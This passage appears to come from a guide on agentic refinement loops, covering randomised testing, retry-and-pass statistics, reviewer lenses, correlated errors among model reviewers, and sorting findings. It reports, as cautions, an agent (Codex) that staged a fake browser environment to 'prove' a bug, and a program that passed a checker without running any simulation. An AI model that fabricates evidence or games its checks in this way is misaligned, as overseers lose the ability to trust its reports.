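Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, argues for testing with random inputs. Luu worked for a processor company that had about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests. The company did no code review by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. In Luu's experience with today's models, randomised testing generally finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms. This is one engineer's account rather than a controlled comparison. Luu also warns that models design such tests badly. A random tester written by a model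 often finds serious bugs within minutes but leaves out basic cases, so somebody has to tell the model how the inputs should vary.

Luu also describes a check that an agent faked. Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug and to prove its answer. Codex produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. A test result counts as outside evidence only if the test ran on the real system, and the safest way to ensure that is to run it somewhere the agent can't alter.

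### Diagnosis by rule and by opinion

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a loop does with and without outside checks. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B) translated problems from English into formal specifications for a solver to work on. Two of the five benchmarks tested logic (whether a conclusion follows from premises), two tested constraint programming (finding a solution, often the best one, within stated limits), and one tested planning (tasks such as stacking blocks).

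A wrong specification usually runs without an error, as did 82.3% of the 1,495 wrong first drafts from the two Claude models. For example, if a premise offers tea or coffee but not both, and the specification allows both, the solver will solve a different problem.

Vaccarino and colleagues compared two ways of repairing such drafts in a single round. In the first, the model looked for errors in its own specification and then rewrote it. If the draft didn't run, the model received the solver's error message instead. In the second, a program applied fixed rules to check, for example, whether the specification declared as many objects as the problem mentioned, whether the premises contradicted each other, and whether the goal could be reached. The model then rewrote the specification using these findings, but the rewrite replaced the old version only if it still ran and the program found less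 wrong with it than before.

When the model revised from its own diagnosis, it broke 1,006 of 8,559 specifications that had been correct, or 11.8%. With the rules and the acceptance step, it broke 110 of 8,528, or 1.3%, and its accuracy averaged over the benchmarks was 12.9 points higher than for the first drafts and 8.7 points higher than with its own diagnosis. On the harder logic benchmark, Haiku fixed 4.1% of all the specifications and broke 7.3% when it used its own diagnosis. With the rules, it fixed 13.1% and broke about 1%.

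The model's own diagnosis helped in constraint programming, but most of that gain probably came from the solver. Many first drafts failed to run, and repairing only those drafts, with only the error messages as feedback, raised accuracy by 10.7 points.

The 1.3% reflects both better diagnosis and the acceptance step. On the logic tasks, with the two Claude models, the rules found a problem in 95.3% of the wrong specifications but also in 42.6% of the correct ones. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported problems in 100% of the wrong specifications and 90.6% of the correct ones, so their findings were almost no help in telling the two apart. The acceptance step then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have spoiled a correct specification. Without it, accuracy fell by 5.1 points in logic and by less in the other two fields. Yet adding the same step to the model's own diagnosis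 gained only 1.1 points on average. The step can block bad rewrites, but the diagnosis still has to identify a real defect before a rewrite can fix it.

Rules like these take work to build. Vaccarino and colleagues derived them by inspecting failed examples, and each formal language needed its own set. The rules also share a weakness with the memo's reviewers, because a specification that leaves out a constraint can still run without errors, leaving the rules nothing to detect.

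### When the feedback is perfect

A model may fail to fix a draft even when it is told exactly what is wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models short writing tasks whose requirements a program could check completely. One set of tasks required an exact word count and certain words or phrases. A second required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. A third required a set number of sentences and forbade some words or limited sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, such as having 112 words instead of 120. The model had up to eight revisions to meet all the requirements at once.

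Mean success over the three sets ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 second at 99.0%. Much of the top two models' success came from the feedback. On the exact-length tasks, only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts were right, but this rose to 32.4% after one revision, 84.3% after three and 99.6% after eight. Claude Opus 5 rose from 7.3% to 99.0%. Other recent models did much worse on these tasks. Qwen3.7 Plus reached 43.0%, compared with 79.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model.

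The gap between the models came from how they revised, not from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues had pairs of models revise identical first drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks, with the same budget. Llama 3.1 8B beat each of three other models by at least 42 percentage points, whether the drafts were its own or the other model's. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%.

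Some of the faults were easy to see in single edits. When told to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, and Qwen3 32B could cut too much and add too little. Of 144 failed runs that continued to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's. Many of the failed runs had already begun to repeat earlier drafts before the extra rounds.

Word counts are an unusual test, and a model that handles them badly may still be good at repairing code. But the fixed-draft method applies to any task. Before improving the feedback, someone running a loop can give two or three models the same flawed drafts and exact findings, and see which one repairs the drafts.

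Reasoning problems are harder to fix than word counts, because the model still has to work out the answer after a correct hint. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second model was given the right answer, and the full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback that explained the error without revealing the answer. Three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, had up to ten attempts at each question. They improved quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback correctly.

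The feedback was sometimes at fault, but for the two versions of Claude, 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task, came from failing to act on clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Making the output more random barely helped. Discarding answers the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues could not find the cause, and neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained it. Different models got stuck on different questions, so it is worth trying another model when one keeps making the same error.

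These solvers are old by now, and the near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the strongest models have become much better at following exact corrections. The writing tasks don't show whether these models have improved as much at using hints on hard reasoning problems.

A reviser has less information to use when it is told only that an answer is wrong. On the same mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. A second attempt fixed 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. The detector was right 88% of the time about whether an answer was wrong, but the accompanying diagnosis of the error type was right only 59% of the time.

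### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose a test accepts every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones, and a loop asks the model for a new program until one passes. The chance that the passing program is correct depends on how often the model gets the task right, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Suppose a check passes every right program and 5% of wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts. If half of the attempts are right, 500 right programs and 25 wrong ones pass, so about 5% of the passing programs are wrong. If only 5% of the attempts are right, 50 right programs and about 48 wrong ones pass, so about 49% of the passing programs are wrong. If the model can't do the task at all, every passing program is wrong, and the first one turns up after 20 attempts on average.

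Iyengar gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *f* the false-pass rate. If the test never rejects a right program, an attempt passes with probability *s* = *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and

chance of ending with a right program within *N* attempts = (*p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of having accepted a right program approaches *p*/*s*, the share of passing programs that are right. With *p* and *f* both at 5%, that chance is 33% after ten attempts and never exceeds 51%. After thirty attempts, it is 49%, and the chance of having accepted a wrong program is about 46%.

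Most workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes a pass on a late attempt especially doubtful. Suppose the loop runs the same test on 100 tasks. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 5% chance on the other 40. The loop retries only the tasks that haven't passed yet.

| Attempt | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0 | 2.2 | 4% |
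| Second | 6.9 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Third | 2.1 | 1.6 | 42% |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1.4 | 48% |

The test is equally strict each time, but the share of wrong programs among those that pass rises because the easy tasks pass early and leave mostly hard ones behind. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the second attempt does barely as much good as harm, and the third does more harm than good. A loop should therefore record how many attempts each result took.

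*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. People rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% to be false passes when the solution first passed on the second attempt, 35% on the third or fourth, and 49% on the fifth to eighth. Some of these were probably right answers with faulty reasoning, which matters less to someone who needs only the answer. Two model judges put the share in the last group at 24.4% and 12.6%, so a model would have been a poor substitute for the human check.

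In a study of short programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of those were wrong. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off everything after the decimal point passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. When a wrong program counted against a model four times as much as a right one counted for it, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if computation was free. Programs that passed were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

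The 5% false-pass rate in the example is optimistic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues put the false-pass rate of the original tests at about 25%. On the harder tasks, where 13% of the model's attempts were right, that rate would make 63% of the passing programs wrong.

These calculations assume independent attempts. A reviser that reads the test results might do better, because it can see what failed, or worse, because it can write code that passes the tests without meeting the requirement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task whose checker gave full marks to a 134-line program that ran no simulation. The program evaluated formulas from the task's specification and set one of the error measures to zero.

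The same audit found 28 defects in the checkers, 24 of which caused them to reject correct work. Such rejections do little harm when a loop can draw another answer, but they can lead a reviser to damage a good one. Even a published answer key can be wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the floor-painting problems in their planning benchmark, 3,086 in all, gave the robot's position as a tile named after the robot and described the layout of the tiles backwards. Every model failed all 58 faulty problems in their sample, with every repair method.

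Letting the model write more tests does not necessarily help. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote tests from a false premise about the task, then used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. Writing more than five tests did not consistently reduce the wrong choices, because the extra tests rested on the same premise. Tests are more useful if they come from the original requirements, real data or someone who hasn't seen the program.

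Testing the check on work known to be wrong gives an estimate of its false-pass rate. If the check rejects all of 60 deliberately broken programs, its false-pass rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%. If it rejects all of only 20, the rate could still be almost 14%. The broken programs should contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes, because a check that catches missing brackets may still miss wrong formulas.

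Keeping some tests out of the loop and running them only once, on the final version, also helps, because the reviser can't tailor its work to results it never sees. In the example where 49% of passing programs were wrong, a second, independent test with the same 5% false-pass rate would cut that share to under 5%. Real tests are rarely so independent, because a wrong program that passes one test is more likely than other wrong programs to pass the next.

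## Choosing the review lenses and the reviewers

Tests, sources and measurements settle only the claims that somebody thought to check. For everything else, a refinement loop depends on its reviewers, who can also suggest new checks. How much they find depends on what they are asked, what they can see, and how often they all miss the same thing.

### Writing a lens

When a model is asked for a review without a specific question, its own tendencies determine which parts of the work it criticises. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, gave four recent models research papers with long appendices and a short request for a conference-style review. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 62% of the weaknesses the models reported drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews written before 2024. The comparison is a little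 unfair because the models' papers had at least 15 pages of appendix and the human reviewers' papers at least 10. The models tended to request more experiments and statistics. Mistakes in an appendix can be serious, but the models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain what problem they are solving and why it matters.

A lens settles that choice in advance. It can be based on a type of defect, a person who will use the work, or a method of checking. The table gives examples of each for the library memo.

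| Basis | Instruction to the reviewer | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type of defect | List every comparison between figures that people may have collected in different ways | The new door sensor |
| Type of defect | Find numbers that depend on a figure the last revision changed | The leftover 21 points |
| User | You vote on the hours tonight. What would you have to ask first? | Missing costs |
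| Method: derive it again | Calculate the rise from the raw counts, without the memo | The wrong 25% |
| Method: search for a counterexample | Find a Saturday this June that was quieter than the same Saturday last June | An average that one busy day pushed up |
| Method: open the source | Copy out the sentence that supports each outside figure | The e-book figure |
| Method: try to refute it | Explain the rise without the longer hours | The sensor, or any other cause |

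Lenses based on types of defect are easy to write from a list of past mistakes, but they cover only the mistakes on the list. A user's point of view is better for finding omissions, because users need things that may not be in the draft. It works only if the instruction describes a decision the user has to make. An instruction such as "You are a meticulous auditor" sets a tone but doesn't give the reviewer a task. Lenses based on a method are usually the safest choice, because the reviewer has to produce something that others can check, such as a calculation or a copied sentence.

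The wording matters too. A weak version of the refutation lens would be:

> Check whether the memo's conclusion is justified and point out any problems.

A model can answer this by calling the conclusion reasonable and recommending more data. A stronger version would be:

> The memo attributes an 18-point rise in Saturday visits to the longer hours. Suppose the longer hours had brought in no additional visitors. List what else could have made this June's count higher than last June's, including changes in how the library counts visitors. For each explanation, quote the sentence in the memo that rules it out, or name the record or person that could. Report only explanations that could change the council's decision. If none could, list the ones you considered.

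The reviewer still wouldn't know about the sensor, but it would probably ask whether the library had changed how it counted. With the stronger wording, the reviewer is also asked to suppose that the claim is false, without being told that it is, and is allowed to report that it found nothing. This matters because Zhang's models turned more right answers into wrong ones when the instruction pushed them to make changes.

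Advice for human reviewers carries over fairly well to AI reviewers. The guideline in *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) tells reviewers of research papers to list the claims, find the evidence for each one, and match the severity of a complaint to the gap between the claim and its evidence. A reviewer who wants another experiment should explain which two possibilities it would distinguish. For models, the order of the answer also matters. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models that review hardware designs written as code, the largest improvement came from asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

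### What each reviewer should see

Withholding the drafting conversation from reviewers is common advice. Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, a procedure for software design documents, is built around it. One model session, the elephant, works out a design with a developer over a long conversation. Fresh sessions, the goldfish, then review the document without seeing that conversation.

In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested the drawbacks of this. A model planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents, and another session wrote a drafting conversation for each document. Three defects were decisions that the document left out. Three contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation, as when the developer asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds and the design specified five minutes. The other three were errors visible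 in the document itself. Claude Opus then reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it, always in a new session. Three model judges decided which defects each review had found.

| Planted defect | Found with document only | Found with document and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision left out | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Requirement contradicted | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Error visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

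The 0.2% results from the study's design, because Farrag threw out any contradiction that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. The bottom row is more informative. It shows that reading the conversation barely affected how well the reviewer found ordinary errors. Reading the conversation helped even when it was long. On 15 documents with conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer found 92% of the missing decisions.

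Every reviewer in the experiment worked in a fresh session, so these results don't contradict the advice to use one. They suggest that a fresh reviewer should also know what the writer and the client agreed. However, the scripted conversations recorded decisions, while a real one may also contain the writer's arguments for a bad step, which a fresh session is meant to keep out. A sensible compromise is to give reviewers the requirements and the decisions without the writer's defence of the draft.

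What a reviewer should see depends on its lens. A clarity reviewer should see only the document, because a reviewer that knows the background can't tell what a stranger would misunderstand. Google's procedure includes such a reader, which has to restate the design in its own words. A reviewer that rederives a result should get the question and the raw data but not the draft's answer, which it might otherwise reproduce. The sources reviewer needs the sources themselves, not the writer's summary. The reviewer that tries to refute the main claim should see everything, including the data collection methods.

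### Whether separate lenses find more

The idea of giving reviewers different viewpoints is older than language models. In perspective-based reading, a technique for inspecting software documents, each inspector reads from the viewpoint of someone such as the tester or the future user. Farrag describes a controlled experiment by Porter and colleagues (1995) in which inspectors who followed scenarios detected more faults in requirements than inspectors who used a checklist or no set method. Farrag also cites Basili and colleagues (1996), who found that teams covered more when they combined inspectors with different perspectives.

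Porter's result is the better evidence for lenses, because it compares one way of reading with another, and extra readers wouldn't explain the difference. Wider coverage from a pooled team is harder to interpret, because almost any team finds more than a single member does. The useful comparison is with a team of the same size whose members all read in the same way. Human inspectors also bring different experience to their roles, while three copies of a model have the same knowledge even when their instructions differ.

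For models, Farrag compared Google's review procedure with one run and with three pooled runs of a single reviewer. Google's procedure has five review stages, carried out by several personas, and a final step that merges their reports. Without the conversation, it found 44.9% of all the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for one run of the single reviewer and 54.4% for three. Excluding the contradictions that no reviewer could see, the five stages found 67% and the single reviewer 75%. The five stages took about nine minutes per document, and the single reviewer took less than two.

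Here extra attempts beat the personas. The merging step caused some of the shortfall. Adding the separate stage reports back raised the share found from 44.9% to 52.0%, although longer reports also gave the judges more chances to credit a match by accident. The stages were also rather general. Two of the five were high-level reviews, and none had a narrow question like those in the table of lenses. Still, the five-stage procedure found nine of the 43 missing decisions that the single reviewer overlooked in all three runs, so the personas did more than repeat the same review more slowly.

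Telling the reviewer which types of defect to look for had a modest effect at most. With a list of types, the single reviewer found 88.4% of the visible errors, compared with 84.4% after a general request. The list did not help it find more of the missing decisions. Farrag ran the general request about a week later on a newer version of the software, so the four-point difference may have another cause.

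Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-Refine*, varied the models rather than the lenses, giving all reviewers the same prompts. The reviewers checked summaries of interviews and meetings for sentences that the original text did not support. Two reviewers discussed each sentence until they agreed, for up to ten rounds. The score gave equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences.

| Reviewers | Interviews | Meetings |
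|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| One Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| One of each | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Adding a second copy of the same model didn't help overall, so the gain from mixing the models can't come simply from having a second reviewer. But that gain was only 1.6 points for interviews and 2.5 for meetings, on about 325 sentences each, and differences that small could easily be chance. For writing critiques, two copies of one model did slightly better than the mixed pair.

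Wan, Chen and colleagues also used the best arrangement for each step to revise whole summaries. On an automatic checker, the meeting summaries scored 82.1 before revision, 87.0 after revision with two copies of GPT-4o in every step, and 87.4 with the mixture of models. The interview summaries scored 74.4, 79.9 and 82.4, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the revision procedure, and mixing models added a little.

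Neither experiment shows that well-chosen lenses beat the same number of general reviews by a model. Anyone who runs a loop regularly can test this by planting known defects in a few old drafts, running three lenses once each and one general reviewer three times, and counting the defects found and the false alarms. Counting false alarms is essential because a larger pool of findings contains more of both. Farrag's three pooled reviews contained about 69 findings per document, compared with 21 in the merged report. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study that pools repeated readings of code, therefore reports a false-alarm rate beside every detection rate.

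### How much the reviewers overlap

Suppose three reviewers each find half of the defects in a draft. If they all find the same half, the team finds 50%. If each reviewer instead has an independent 50% chance of finding any given defect, all three miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the team finds 87.5% of the defects on average.

Most teams probably fall between these figures, because some defects are easy for everyone. Suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still finds half of all defects, but three reviewers together find 99.9% of the easy ones and 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall.

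Reviewers with well-chosen lenses can find more defects together than reviewers whose misses are independent. Suppose there are three equally common types of defect, and each of three reviewers specializes in a different type, finding 90% of that type and 30% of the other two. Each reviewer again finds 50% of all defects. But the team misses a defect only if the specialist and both other reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, so the team finds about 95%.

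Repeated runs of one reviewer are far from independent. Farrag's document-only reviewer found 62.4% of the missing decisions per run. Three independent runs at that rate would together have found about 95%, but its three runs found 70%. It found 79 of the 141 decisions in every run, 19 in only some runs, and 43 in none.

Overlap is also growing in real peer review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured it as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises ten problems, another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 25%. At ICLR, the average rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews raised slightly more problems, but a third review of a paper added only 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12. Two reviews that a detector flagged as containing model-written text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than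 two unflagged reviews of the same paper. However, model use may explain only part of the change, because overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and the detector flags some reviews that a person wrote and a model polished.

A person may therefore be a more useful second reviewer than another model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers of papers from the Nature family of journals made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Pairs of one AI reviewer and one person overlapped less than the AI pairs did.

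### The effective number of reviewers

When reviewers give scores, there is a standard formula for how much their errors overlap. Let *n* reviewers have errors of equal size, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's error tells nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they err together by the same amount. If the variance (the average squared size) of one reviewer's error is *v*, the variance of the error in their average score is

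(*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With *m* independent reviewers, it would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Eight reviewers with ρ = 0.3 count as 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand reviewers with that correlation would count as fewer than 3.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote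 of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors were independent.

Other panels give similar results. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shops, count as about 2.6 independent judges. The 13 judges in *RoPoLL* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.49 on two sets of answers and 0.71 on another. A panel of any size counts as at most 2.0 independent judges at a correlation of 0.49, and at most 1.4 at 0.71.

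A third or fourth reviewer may be pointless for scoring but can still help find defects. The formula does not measure how many defects a team finds. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it describes an average of standardised errors. An average improves when one reviewer's mistake cancels another's, but a search for defects improves whenever one reviewer finds something the others missed.

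Two teams of reviewers can have the same correlations and still miss different shares of the defects. Suppose a draft's defects fall into four equal groups. One reviewer finds groups 1 and 2, and another finds groups 1 and 3. If a third finds groups 2 and 3, the team misses group 4, a quarter of the defects. If the third instead finds groups 1 and 4, the team misses nothing. In both teams, every reviewer finds half of the defects and every pair shares exactly one group, so every correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective reviewers. Choosing reviewers for a loop therefore requires looking at which defects each one adds.

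### Eight models and 1,404 papers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a mixed panel in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, published on 3 December. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the models' scores and the weaknesses they raised with those of human reviewers. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another person's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight reviews of a paper combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

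A panel that covers more than half of the human complaints is doing reasonably well, because human reviewers also overlook most of what other human reviewers notice, as the 3.4% overlap on Nature-family papers suggests. Some of the complaints the panel missed may also have been wrong. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the main measure of omissions doesn't credit the models for problems that only they raised. Still, it is worrying that eight reviewers from different model families missed a third or half of the complaints. Someone who adds models to a loop until they stop finding anything new could still be missing a large class of defects.

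Newsroom America reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In another test, nine models each acted as the editor who decides on a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had used those reviews to make their decisions. The result on ratings is enough to justify having each reviewer submit its findings before it sees anyone else's.

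Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including more varied models, reminders of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None made the models' judgements independent while also improving the panel's scores. Such attempts may fail because the overlap comes from training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

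Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, gives a less troubling explanation, that models fail together mostly because some questions are hard. Across 27,842 test items, the median agreement between models was 0.498 after allowing for chance. Once Zinner adjusted for each item's difficulty, the remaining correlation was about zero (−0.018), though a later test of ten models found a small positive one. Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

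The two probably disagree because they measure difficulty differently. Kohli calls an item difficult if people disagree about it. The kind of adjustment Zinner used estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that is easy for people counts as difficult if every model gets it wrong. This definition is reasonable for studying models, but it attributes the models' shared blind spots to the question. The distinction hardly matters when choosing reviewers, since another model is unlikely to help in either case.

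### A reviewer from another developer

Correlated errors weaken the case for using a different developer's model, but they don't remove it. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of two judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, and those of judges from different families 0.34. By the formula, two judges from one family are equivalent to 1.31 independent judges, and two from different families to 1.49. A second judge from the same family therefore adds about a third as much as an independent one would, and a second judge from a different family about half as much. Changing the prompt within the same family added little by comparison. However, the prompts were all for the same labelling task, so this result is weak evidence about lenses that have a reviewer look for something different.

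Programmers report larger benefits. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the developer paddo describes a routine in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews program changes after Claude has reviewed them. Claude then checks the new findings against the code. The log covers 51 of these second reviews over five weeks. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

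paddo is open about the weaknesses of these numbers. Claude had done its reviews at medium effort. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and all 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample.

The biggest weakness is that the log doesn't report what a second Claude review of the same changes would have found. Since Farrag's reviewer found 19 of the 141 missing decisions in some runs but not others, another Claude review would probably have caught some of these bugs too. To find out how many, one could give each change to a fresh Claude session and to a model from another developer, at similar effort, and count the confirmed bugs that only one of them found.

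Some evidence suggests that a different model would still have done better. paddo also replays old programming tasks and grades the results with the tests that accompanied the original fix. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80. Running Opus or GPT-6 Sol again would not have removed these faults. On another task, though, every model failed. These results also come from writing code, and a model may notice a mistake when reviewing that it makes when writing.

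A different developer's model is therefore worth trying, and *RTLReviewBench* also recommends combining different models over asking one model again. But testing whether models make different mistakes is more reliable than going by developer, because Zinner found that which models failed on the same items had almost nothing to do with who had made them. A much weaker model may add mainly false alarms, and in Kohli's panel on another set of sentences, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote only 77.7%. Using another company's service also means sending it the draft, which may not be acceptable for confidential work.

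paddo doesn't know whether Grok adds anything to Codex, and admits to liking it because it disagrees. Anthropic's team, by paddo's account, tests its reviewers on past incidents and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score rises. For a loop that revises the work as well, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) applies the stricter test of counting fixes and new faults in the final program.

### When agreement carries information

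Agreement between models can still mean a good deal when the task is well defined. Na and Kim had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 sort 470 comments from peer reviews into three groups: those that assessed a paper's claims and methods ("the ablations don't report variance"), those that judged its value ("the gains are marginal"), and those that fitted neither description. Five people sorted the same comments, and their most common answer for each served as the reference.

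The panel's label matched the human label in 407 of 430 cases (94.7%) when the three models agreed, and in 23 of 40 (57.5%) when they disagreed. A panel of three open-weight models gave almost the same figures, 95.8% and 56.5%. Kohli's judges were right 72.0% of the time overall, but 90.9% of the time on items where all nine agreed. So even when errors are correlated, disagreement is a good sign that an answer needs checking.

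The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because about 86% of the comments were assessments according to the human reference, and a program that gave every comment that label would have matched 86% of the time. Because the models agreed on most of the comments, most of the panel's errors (23 of 40) had unanimous labels. Someone who checked only the disagreements would efficiently find 17 errors by looking at 9% of the comments, but would miss the other 23. Na and Kim warn against treating unanimity as a reason to skip inspection.

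Agreement was also unusually easy to interpret in this task, because each model had to give every comment one of three labels under a written definition. A general review has no such list of items. When three reviewers report nothing, they may all have examined a sentence and found it sound, or none of them may have considered it. A lens that requires a verdict and evidence for each claim lets the reader tell which happened.

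## Sorting the findings and revising without doing damage

Some of the findings in the reviews are wrong, so a person or another model has to decide which ones the reviser should act on. A careful round has six steps after the reviews arrive.

1. Merge duplicates. Two findings are duplicates if one edit would fix both, however differently the reviewers word them. The merged entry should keep each reviewer's evidence, because findings easily get lost here, as some did when Google's design-review procedure combined its reports.
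2. Demand evidence. For claims about how a program behaves, Anthropic suggests requiring the file and line, "not an inference from naming." In a report, the evidence could be the disputed sentence together with the source or calculation that contradicts it. The reviewer who thought the library's four Saturdays added up to 7,380 would have had to write out the sum.
3. Confirm each finding with a separate check. An outside check is best. Failing that, a fresh model session can look at the finding and the draft and decide whether the defect exists. If it can't tell, the finding should wait for more evidence or go to a person.
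4. Rank the confirmed findings by severity. Anthropic's review service has one label for bugs to fix before merging, one for minor issues and one for bugs that were there before the change. The last label keeps old problems from taking over the review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), a reviewer at Anthropic spent most of its effort on existing code. Anthropic also suggests reporting at most five minor issues, and no new ones after the first review.
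5. Revise only what the check confirmed.
6. Rerun all the earlier checks, including those that have nothing to do with the edit, and keep the old version until the new one passes. In the library memo, correcting the 25% made the 21 points wrong.

If confirming findings takes a lot of work, it makes sense to rank them first and check only the serious ones. The minor ones can wait, but they shouldn't go to the reviser unchecked.

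### How false alarms add up

Suppose each lens raises a false alarm on 5% of sound work, and the lenses err independently. With three lenses, 14% of sound work gets at least one false alarm. With ten, 40% does (1 − 0.95^10). If the ten lenses review the same sound draft five times and err independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The true figure is usually lower because real reviewers' errors overlap. If all ten lenses always erred on the same drafts, they would flag only 5% of sound work. Overlapping errors also make a panel miss defects.

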